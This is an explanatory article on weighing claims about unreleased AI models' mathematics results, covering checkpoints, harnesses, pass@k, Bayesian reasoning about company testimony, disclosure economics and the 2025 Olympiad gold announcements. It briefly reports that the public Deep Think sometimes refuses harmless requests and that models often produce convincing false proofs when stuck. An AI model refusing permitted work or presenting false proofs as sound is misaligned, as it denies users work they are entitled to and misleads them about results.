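# Capability claims about unreleased AI models in mathematics

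## What an unreleased model is and what outsiders can check

Many of the strongest mathematical results that AI companies have announced since late 2024 came from models that the public cannot run. These models are called internal, unreleased or experimental. The company uses such a model for its own work and may later release it, release a different model under a similar name, or release nothing. Mathematicians can often check what the model has produced, but without access to it, they have a much harder time finding out how good it is and what it took to get the result.

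In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for pre-university students. Eleven days later, Google released a system called Deep Think to paying subscribers. In Google's internal evaluation, this system reached bronze level on the same problems. Google was open about the difference. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes the product as a faster "variation" of the gold-level model, which took hours to work through a hard problem. The shared name still caused confusion, even at Google. When Google's Logan Kilpatrick announced the release, he first wrote that the model that won the gold medal was now available, then posted a "quick correction".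 The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded both posts on his blog.

### What stands behind a model's name

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights gradually, and the company saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints from one training run can differ considerably in ability, so "the model" in an announcement may refer to more than one checkpoint. In September 2026 OpenAI set an internal model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while the model was still in training. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) mentions that the company switched to a further-trained version partway through. Anyone hoping to test the model that solved Navier–Stokes would therefore need to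 know which version to test.

A model usually runs inside a harness, the code that gives it tools such as web search or the ability to run programs, runs several attempts or agents, and selects an answer. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's test score measures the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* similarly notes that two products can run on the same underlying model and still feel completely different.

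In February 2026, OpenAI credited a proof in theoretical physics to "an internal scaffolded version of GPT-5.2" ("scaffold" is another word for harness), while the accompanying paper credited "a new internal OpenAI model". Members of the Lean community (2026) noted on their forum that the paper did not explain how the scaffolded version worked. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had built a new harness around a known model or used a new model.

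Then there is test-time compute, the computation a model spends on answering, as opposed to the computation the company spent on training it. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by following several lines of thought at once and combining them, and Deep Think does both. The range is enormous. OpenAI announced an Olympiad gold of its own in July 2025, and its researcher Noam Brown remarked that the model behind it "thinks for hours", where the company's earlier reasoning model o1 had thought for seconds. (The software developer's blog again has the record: Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.)

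A released model is one that any member of the public can use, free or for payment. Google gave the full gold model to a small group of mathematicians in August 2025, but by this definition it remained unreleased.

### How the announced system and the product can differ

The most obvious difference between an unreleased model and the released product is in their weights. A company may release an earlier checkpoint, a later one, or a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, without changing the product's name. In September 2025, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached gold level at a university programming contest. Subscribers already had a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as Breuer (2025) called it in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

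Even if the released product has the same weights as the unreleased model, it may use less compute per question. A company can afford hours of reasoning on six contest problems, but doing the same for millions of customers would be too expensive, and customers don't want to wait that long.

The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. Suppose a system solves a certain problem with probability *p* on a single try, and suppose the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

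1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

which evaluators call pass@k. With *p* at 10% and *k* at 32, it comes to about 97%. So a system that fails nine times in ten can look nearly infallible, provided that something in the harness recognises the good attempt among the 32. That proviso is easy to meet when a computer can check each proof and hard to meet when the answer is a bare number. Published comparisons do not always hold attempts equal, either. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the Olympiad score for Deep Think comes from single attempts and the scores for rival models from the best of 32, a comparison that handicaps Google's own product. A harness can also multiply agents that talk to one another, and the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 of them running at once.

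Special tuning probably doesn't explain why the public version scored only bronze. Luong and Lockhart report that Google DeepMind gave its Olympiad system extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. The public version's model card lists the same extra training and the same collection of solutions. Only the hints are missing from the model card, and they are unlikely to account for the difference between the medals. The hours of reasoning are a more likely explanation, though Google has not published the comparison needed to test this.

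Companies also alter a model before selling it. They speed it up and add safety measures, which for Deep Think included product-level filtering. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the public model sometimes refuses harmless requests, which probably matters little in geometry but could matter more for questions near cryptography. Changes can also add abilities. The Deep Think that subscribers use can run code and search the web, whereas OpenAI's gold-level model worked on the Olympiad problems without tools.

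### Three claims in one announcement

A company that announces a result may be making three separate claims. The claim about the result is that a given proof or answer is correct. The claim about production is that a given model produced it under stated conditions, such as time, tools, compute and human help. The claim about ability is that the model would succeed at a certain rate on other problems of the same kind.

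Google DeepMind made all three claims in its announcement of 21 July 2025. Its claim about the result was that five of the six solutions were complete and correct, for 35 points out of 42. This claim is very well supported, because the solutions are online and the contest's own coordinators marked them by the criteria they use for students.

The company says an advanced Gemini model wrote these proofs in ordinary mathematical language, working directly from the official problem statements and within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. Readers have to take the company's word for this. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in a closing note that the IMO's review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

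The claim about ability is mostly implicit. "Gold-medal standard" suggests that the system would do roughly as well on next year's paper, but six problems are weak evidence for that. Even if the six were a random draw from all Olympiad problems, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99% (the exact 95% confidence interval). They were not a random draw, because they all came from one year's paper, with its own mix of easy and hard problems.

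The temptation is to treat the certificate for the proofs as a certificate for the model. The coordinators certified five proofs.

### Checking and reproducing

Checking a result means examining the answer, which requires only the answer and a person or program competent to judge it. Reproducing a result means running the system again under the conditions the company described to see whether it reaches the result again. This requires the model, the harness, the prompts and enough compute.

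Checking a proof can settle the claim about the result, because a correct proof is correct no matter who or what wrote it. Quanta Magazine reported, for example, that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result was not available to the public, but that a formal computer check still gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Checking does much less to settle the other two claims. A valid proof that solves a problem open for decades is some evidence of ability, but the proof alone doesn't show whether the model found it in an hour from one prompt or needed thousands of agents and a mathematician steering them.

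Rerunning the system helps check the claim about how a result was produced. A successful rerun shows that the system can produce the result under the stated conditions. It doesn't prove that the original run went as described, though most people would be satisfied. A failed rerun is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If a system succeeds on one run in five, five reruns will all fail about a third of the time.

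By the time a model is released, its training data may include the solution it is supposed to rediscover. The research group Epoch AI ran into this when it tested the public version of Deep Think on two problems from the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that the problems were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so a correct solution could show only that the model can repeat known results. Failures could still be informative, and the model failed all ten attempts at each problem.

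Checking the claim about ability requires more than a rerun: the model's success rate on many problems it has not seen. This rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, so a company's selection of its best results can't provide it. An outsider can measure it only with access to the system.

How much outsiders can check depends on what the company releases. A written proof needs experts to read it, and a computer-checked proof needs fewer of them. If the company releases only a score on a secret test, outsiders have no proofs or answers to examine.

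Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A small core program, the kernel, does the final checking, and outsiders can run separately written checkers on the same proof in case the kernel has a bug. A shared library called Mathlib supplies definitions and proved results to build on. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions into which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard divided the whole job: whether the theorem as written in Lean says what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it was supposed to prove, and whether the proof passes only because of a bug in the kernel. None of these questions concerns the proof's author, and a flawless Lean file may contain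 no trace of how many attempts came before it.

The IMO began in 1959. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six students, who work on six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 7 points, human markers grade full written proofs, and about 8% of contestants win gold. The IMO is useful for testing AI mainly because its problems are new each year and require little advanced knowledge, but having only six problems is a weakness.

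FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics benchmarks from Epoch AI. At the time of the Deep Think evaluation it had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. The answers are typically a whole number or an exact expression, which makes them easy to mark, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer by dubious reasoning. Epoch AI has published only twelve problems, to keep the rest out of training data. However, it disclosed that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's creation, held problems and solutions for 247 of the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 30 of the 50 in Tier 4. When a company reports its own FrontierMath score for an internal model, outsiders see neither the questions nor the model's answers, so they cannot check even the score.

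### The main announcements

- December 2024: OpenAI announces a FrontierMath score for o3, a reasoning model that it releases the following April.
- 19 July 2025: OpenAI announces gold-level performance at the IMO by an experimental model.
- 21 July 2025: Google DeepMind announces the same for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think.
- April 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which it had used internally to find a proof about Ramsey numbers, according to the Lean project's timeline.
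- May 2026: OpenAI publishes a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture by an unreleased model.
- August 2026: OpenAI, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI publishes its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, announces a mass release of results from an internal model, 722 papers by the count of Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.
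- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

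## How far an untestable report should change a belief

When a company describes what an internal model did, outsiders must decide how far to believe the company before they can run the model themselves, if they ever can. The company knows more than they do and gains from making a good impression. Economists and philosophers have long studied such reports, mostly with salesmen, doctors and rival scientists in mind, and much of their work applies to AI companies.

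### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how much to change a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, meaning three chances that a claim is true for every seven that it is false. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* has the odds form in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

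In an invented example, a company announces that its internal model solves at least half the problems of a certain kind. Before the announcement, a mathematician thought there was a 30% chance that this was true. She thinks there was a 90% chance that the company would announce it if it were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Multiplying her prior odds of 3:7 by 9 gives 27:7, or a probability of about 79%.

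An interested party's unsupported claim has therefore moved her from doubt to fair confidence. That shift depends almost entirely on the 10%, her estimate of how likely the company would be to make this claim if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here, the competing hypothesis is that the company has a weaker model but would issue the same press release. The table keeps her prior at 30% and varies the company's situation.

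| The company's situation | Chance of announcing if true | Chance of announcing if false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Strong incentive to exaggerate | 90% | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| Would announce regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| Exposure likely and expensive | 90% | 2% | 45 | 95% |

The strength of a report as evidence depends only on the ratio between the share of its true claims that a company announces and the share of its false ones. A secretive company that announces 18% of its true claims and 2% of its false ones still has a ratio of 9.

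A company that is raising money, or whose rival has just announced something similar, may read its own data generously without lying, for instance by counting a nearly complete proof as a success. The risk of being caught discourages exaggeration, but that risk is often lowest for the claims that are hardest to test. If the model goes on sale next month, customers will soon notice an exaggeration. If the company never releases it, the main danger is that an employee will reveal the exaggeration.

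A record of past claims helps, though people tend to misread it. Suppose outsiders eventually test 20 of a company's announcements and find that 18 were true, when about half would have been expected to be true before they were announced. The announcements raised the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, multiplying them by 9. Now the company makes a much more surprising claim, which an informed reader would have given a 5% chance of being true. Multiplying the odds by 9 again raises them from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, or about 32%, so the claim is still probably false despite the company's 90% record.

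A company that has built a reputation for accuracy can also take advantage of it later. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, describes a model in which certifiers, the firms that vouch for other firms' products, report accurately for a while and then exploit the trust they have earned. Outsiders can take a long time to tell an honest error from a manipulation. The details of a company's record matter too. Google's Deep Think fell from gold to bronze between announcement and release, but Google published the lower result itself. The disclosure is a reason to trust Google's reporting, though the drop suggests that its first figure should not be taken as a forecast of the product's performance.

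Further reports add little if they rest on the same evidence as the first. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would take the mathematician from 30% to about 97%. But a blog post and six enthusiastic messages from employees probably all rest on the same internal test, so after the first, the rest should hardly change her estimate.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

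An accurate announcement can still be weak evidence of a model's ability. Suppose Model A attempted 20 open problems and solved ten, while Model B attempted 500, including the same 20, and solved only the same ten. If their makers publish every proof, the two lists will be identical and every proof will be correct, even though Model A's success rate is 50% and Model B's is 2%.

If a company keeps running its model until it has ten proofs, it will have a list of ten whether the model is like A or like B. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, so by Bayes' rule the list should not change how likely a reader thinks Model A is.

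If the company had named ten problems in advance and reported on all of them, five proofs would be far better evidence of a high success rate than ten proofs from an unknown number of problems. If the ten problems were independent and equally hard, a model with a 50% success rate would solve at least five of them about 62% of the time. For a model with a 2% success rate, the chance would be less than one in a million.

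*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this kind of selection. A salesman has *N* pieces of data about his product, and the buyer has time for only *k* of them. The salesman may hide data but may not falsify any. Milgrom proved that there is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, where the salesman always shows the *k* most favourable pieces. The buyer therefore assumes that the hidden pieces are no better than the worst one shown.

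That correction works because the buyer knows how many pieces there are. Milgrom mentions, but does not pursue, a version in which *N* is uncertain and nobody can verify it. Someone reading an AI company's list of proofs is closer to that situation, because they don't know whether the company left out ten failures or ten thousand.

### What silence suggests

A company could solve the problem by publishing the number of attempts. If it doesn't, readers have to decide what to make of the omission. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News: Representation Theorems and Applications* (Milgrom, 1981) both conclude that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about information a seller withholds.

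Grossman's example is a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. He may be vague but may not lie. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so he may as well write the true number. This argument doesn't require competition, and Grossman was especially interested in new products with a single seller, where buyers know least and the temptation to mislead is greatest.

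With several sellers, the argument works in steps, in a process economists call unraveling. Suppose five companies have models with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 50%, about each. The companies at 90% and 70% therefore publish their rates, because they do better than that average. The average among the silent companies is now 30%, so the company at 50% publishes as well. That lowers the average to 20%, and the company at 30% follows. Only the company at 10% stays silent, and readers can infer that its model is the worst.

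Real markets often fail to unravel. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several look doubtful for an AI company.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Zhu (2015) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*, disclosure is costly, so a manager reveals only news above a threshold. In the example above, suppose publishing costs a company as much as it would gain from a rise of 25 percentage points in its assumed success rate. The companies at 90% and 70% still publish. The company at 50% would gain only 20 points over the silent average of 30%, so it stays silent. Readers can now infer from silence only that a company's rate is 50% or lower, which is much less damning than 10%.

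The most obvious reason for a firm to withhold details is to protect trade secrets. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Rivals would learn what a proof costs from the compute used, and the prompts and harness would help them copy the result. A count of problems attempted and solved would reveal much less, so silence about failures is probably more suspicious than silence about compute.

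The argument also depends on sellers knowing the quality of what they sell. A company whose staff have tried a model on hundreds of problems, with different prompts and varying amounts of help, may never have worked out a success rate. Forcing it to publish one could backfire. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which mandatory disclosure leads sellers to collect less information, and give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to report the results. A seller may also worry that publishing a good figure this year will oblige it to publish next year's, which may be worse by chance alone.

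People also don't always assume the worst when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided whether to pass on private information to others. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company with mediocre figures can therefore benefit from withholding them.

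The biggest obstacle for unreleased models, though, is verification. Grossman's argument covers statements that a third party can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. It does not cover a doctor's statement that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody has settled what "best" means. Milgrom's result has a stricter requirement, that the buyer can tell whether the seller has held anything back, and outsiders can't tell this about an internal model. Even a company with an excellent success rate cannot prove it by publishing the number, so it gains less from publishing, and the unraveling may never start.

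Grossman suggests that when buyers can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a product such as a car, but can easily see whether it breaks down, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Similarly, an AI company could promise that by a fixed date it will give outside testers the exact version it described.

A company's silence about a model's success rate is still evidence, and a reader can use Bayes' rule to weigh it. Suppose the reader thinks a high rate and a low rate are equally likely. If trade secrets would keep the company quiet 60% of the time with a high rate and 90% of the time with a low one, silence lowers the probability of a high rate from 50% to 40%. If the company would stay quiet only 10% of the time with a high rate, and still 90% of the time with a low one, silence lowers that probability to 10%. Grossman and Milgrom describe the extreme case, in which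 a company with good figures would never stay quiet.

### Reproducibility against testimony

A stricter reader may reject these calculations because nobody measured the mathematician's 10%, and 45% would have left her below even odds. One response is to give a claim almost no weight until somebody outside the company has reproduced it.

This position has respectable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* quotes the philosopher Stephen Braude, who called reproducibility a "demarcation criterion between science and nonscience". It also quotes the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who argue that science differs from other approaches because scientists publicly disclose the basis of their claims, so that in principle anyone can reproduce them. A report about a model that only its maker can run does not meet this standard. There is also a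 practical argument that companies have less reason to let others test their models if they can earn full credit without doing so.

However, people, including scientists, learn most of what they know from others. Lipton (1998) observes in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that people need others even to know their own birthdays. David Hume, a skeptic, wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

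Scientists have also accepted results that nobody reproduced. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump so expensive and complicated that others could hardly have copied it from his descriptions. According to the historian Friedrich Steinle, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, no one doubted the results, probably because Guericke performed his experiments before large audiences. This precedent gives AI companies' claims only limited support, because Guericke's audiences watched the pump work, whereas readers of an announcement usually see only the model's output.

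Ignoring untestable reports also leads to errors. If the mathematician's estimates are right, about 79 of every 100 such announcements are true, so someone who ignores them and stays at 30% will be badly wrong about most of them. Giving a report no weight means estimating its likelihood ratio at exactly 1, which is often a worse estimate than 9.

Philosophers fall into two main camps on how much trust a speaker deserves by default, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Otherwise, they argue, people could justifiably believe any random blogger. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. They point out that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer,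 despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

A company praising its own product differs from that stranger. Its commercial interest is plausibly the kind of reason for doubt that non-reductionists allow for, so both camps would want to know more about the company before believing it. Its record on other subjects may not help much. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, objects to treating testimony as a single category, because the same people can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. A company that has never published a false proof may still be careless in describing how much its mathematicians helped.

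It makes sense for scientists to require reproduction before treating a claim as established, but requiring it before changing what we expect means ignoring too much evidence. How much evidence is ignored depends on the claim.

### Applying both views to the three claims

When the company publishes a proof that outsiders can check, the two sides have little to disagree about in the claim about the result. They disagree about a score on a secret test, for which outsiders have only the company's word.

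The claim about production concerns a single past event, for which testimony is often the best evidence available. Testimony deserves more weight when it is specific. The company takes a real risk in saying "The model worked for four hours without internet access", because many employees could know if that were false. It takes much less risk in saying "The model worked largely autonomously".

Reproduction has its own weakness, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. When a second experiment fails to match the first, either the first result was wrong or the second experiment wasn't a proper copy, and scientists may have no agreed way to decide which. Psychologists faced this problem with the "Mozart effect", the idea that listening to Mozart improves some mental abilities. When later studies failed to find the effect, Frances Rauscher, who had first reported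 it, replied that they had tested the wrong kind of spatial ability. If a released model can't find a proof that an internal model found, the company can similarly reply that the released model is a different checkpoint or had less compute, and it may well be right.

Failed attempts to reproduce a result are still evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a calculation by Brian Earp and David Trafimow, in which an admirer of a researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the researcher's result is true. One failed replication, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, cuts the odds to 25 to 1. After ten failures, with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are about 0.54 to 1, and the admirer now thinks the result is probably false. The ratios depend on how good the replications are. A failure by a much smaller model run for a few minutes would have a ratio close to 1, so it should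 barely change the odds.

The claim about ability deserves some weight when the company has published a difficult proof, although the strict view is strongest here because companies often word such claims vaguely. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a million attempts would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a solution. A correct proof is therefore strong evidence that the model, with its harness and any human help, was much better than that. It doesn't show whether the model would solve half of similar problems or one in 500.

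## The 2025 Olympiad results from private models

When OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-level results at the 2025 IMO, publicly available models could not have won even a bronze medal. The results are easy to accept because both companies published their proofs. It is much harder to say how the companies obtained the proofs or how well the models would do on another exam.

### How public models scored that week

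MathArena, a project run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests AI models on contest problems soon after each contest, before the solutions can find their way into training data. In July 2025 it gave the six IMO problems to five leading public models, and it was generous with compute. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. The team went through this four times, and human judges marked the submitted proofs without knowing which model had written them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, report these averages:

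| Model | Points out of 42 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

A bronze medal required 19 points and a gold required 35. The mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that none of the five models produced a completely correct solution. This slightly understates Gemini's performance, since it solved problem 3 in the best of its four runs, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

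Even these scores depended heavily on selection. One of MathArena's judges looked through some of the raw proofs, found many very weak, and estimated that without the tournament the scores would have been below 10%, or about four points. If that holds for Gemini, choosing among 32 attempts more than tripled its score. Readers of the companies' announcements would therefore want to know how many attempts each proof was chosen from.

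### OpenAI's experimental model

The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on 19 July that an experimental reasoning model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points. His announcement, which Willison copied to his blog, describes conditions much like the students', with two sessions of 4.5 hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Wei said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "many months". Wei said that the forthcoming GPT-5 was a different model. GPT-5 scored 16 points when MathArena later gave it the same problems, which is consistent with Wei's statement.

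OpenAI hired the three medallists itself, as Wei explained in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. This conflict of interest is mild because anyone competent can re-mark the published proofs. Epoch AI compared both companies' proofs with the standard solutions and found no logical gaps.

The proofs read like hurried notes. Noam Brown, another member of the team, said that they had considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but decided to post the originals. The proof for problem 1 uses paragraphs of algebra for a step that a human solver can see from the picture and state in one sentence. A mathematician who was secretly repairing the proof would probably have used the shorter argument. This is modest evidence that a model wrote the proofs, but it does not show how many others the company discarded.

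According to the interview, the core team was three people and the final push took about two months. They were not certain of winning gold. When Brown offered a bet on it two months before the contest, a colleague put the chance below one in three. Wei thought the model would struggle more than the students on some sets of questions and do very well on others, and that the 2025 exam fell somewhere in the middle. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the third member, said that late in the project they let the model think for hours rather than minutes, and that the gains surprised them.

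Brown also said in the interview that the team had scaled up "parallel compute", with "a multi-agent component" whose details he would not give. The first announcements had not mentioned this. In July his colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described the model as a next-word prediction machine with "no tools no nothing". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that another colleague, Jerry Tworek, had said the model received "very little IMO-specific work". Both statements are compatible with Brown's, since agents can work together without outside tools. But someone who had read only those two would probably have pictured a single model writing a single answer.

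On problem 6 the team used a lot of compute, and the system eventually returned "no answer". Wei saw this as progress, because models often produce a convincing false proof when they are stuck. Epoch AI found the claim plausible. Outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI published nothing for problem 6. They also can't tell whether the model itself declined to answer or the harness rejected many bad attempts.

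### Google DeepMind's model and its official marks

Google DeepMind's model solved the same five problems and also scored 35. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score in a statement that Luong and Lockhart quote, and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called this the first official gold-level grading of an AI system.

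OpenAI had no such grading. Brown replied that the IMO had emailed the company roughly two months earlier about a Lean version of the contest. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on natural-language reasoning, and that nobody had approached it about a natural-language option. Both men's statements are in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a long blog post that also covers the dispute over whether OpenAI announced too soon after the closing ceremony.

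The coordinators who officially mark students' work follow confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders, and consult each other to keep their marks consistent. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* contrasts this process with the closing party, where company representatives walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, a blog post by a volunteer who helped with the grading, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Neither post names the company with the laptops. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO endorsed Google's 35 points, but the two posts leave some doubt about whether Google's proofs went through the same full process as a student's.

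The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) quotes another statement, obtained from the host organisation, in which Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's official grading gives its claim no advantage over OpenAI's on any of these points.

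Google's description of the model could also mislead. Thang Luong, who led the project, told Axios that the contest model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that the company already offered. This may well be true of the weights, since *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper about MathArena, identifies Gemini 2.5 Pro as the contest model's base. But even with 32 attempts per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points on the same problems, more than 20 points below the contest model. The public Deep Think reached only bronze level.

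### What one point was worth

The gold cutoff in 2025 was 35, and both systems reached it with five perfect scores and a zero. If a marker had taken one point off any of the five proofs, the total would have been 34, a silver medal. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified scale for Olympiad proofs, on which an almost correct solution with minor errors earns 6 out of 7.

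A system with an independent 95% chance of full marks on each of the first five problems, and no chance of scoring on the sixth, would win gold only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per problem, the chance falls to 59%. A single point on problem 6 would have let the system lose a point elsewhere and still win gold. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, counts 45 students who got one point on that problem and ten who got between two and five.

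This matters more for OpenAI, because the contest's coordinators never officially marked its proofs. Even if three medallists agree that a proof is correct, they may be more lenient about a skipped step than a coordinator with a marking scheme. One commenter on the coordinator's post read both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, but complained that OpenAI's answer to problem 4 repeated itself.

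Losing one point would have changed the headlines about the two models far more than the evidence of their mathematical ability, since scores of 34 and 35 indicate nearly the same ability. Both models scored 35, the minimum for gold. Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, and Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 won gold, so about 41 students also scored exactly 35. With 34 points, the models would have ranked below all of those students and won silver, as Google's specialised systems did in 2024 with 28 points.

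### How test conditions change a score

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded in July with three posts on Mastodon. He argued that the capability of AI varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a tool gets and with how people report the results. It is tempting, he wrote, to treat capability instead as a "singular quantity", so that a task is either within reach or not.

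He gave the example of an IMO team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, or lets them use textbooks and the internet. The leader might also let all six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, or submit only the best of their six solutions. With such changes, students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold. The table compares these changes with what the two companies have disclosed.

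| Change to the exam | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 4.5-hour sessions; total compute not published | 4.5-hour limit; total compute not published |
| Rewritten questions | Official wording | Official wording |
| Reference material and tools | None | A curated collection of solutions; no mention of other tools |
| Students work together | Several agents; number and method withheld | "Parallel thinking"; number of lines not published |
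| Hints | None disclosed; prompts not published | General advice on IMO problems; wording not published |
| Only the best solution submitted | Selection method not published | Selection method not published |

Both companies stressed the time limit, but it is less strict than it sounds. Tao imagined a machine that speeds up time, so that months pass for the students during a 4.5-hour exam. Running many copies of a model at once has a similar effect. In 4.5 hours, 1,000 copies would do a total of 4,500 hours of work, equivalent to more than six months of continuous work by one copy. Neither company has said even roughly how many copies it ran.

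In Tao's last scenario, a team that finds no satisfactory solution withdraws without anyone learning that it took part. AI companies could have done this in 2025. Students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, but according to the coordinator's post, no formal rules governed the companies' participation.

Tao added that he would not comment on self-reported results if the company had not disclosed its method before the competition. He later edited the post to say that he didn't have any single result in mind. Disclosure beforehand matters because a company that explains its method afterwards could have tried several setups and described only the one that worked. If a company ran five different setups, each with a 30% chance of gold, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google did this. They could have removed the doubt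 with a short public statement before the contest naming the model, the harness and the graders.

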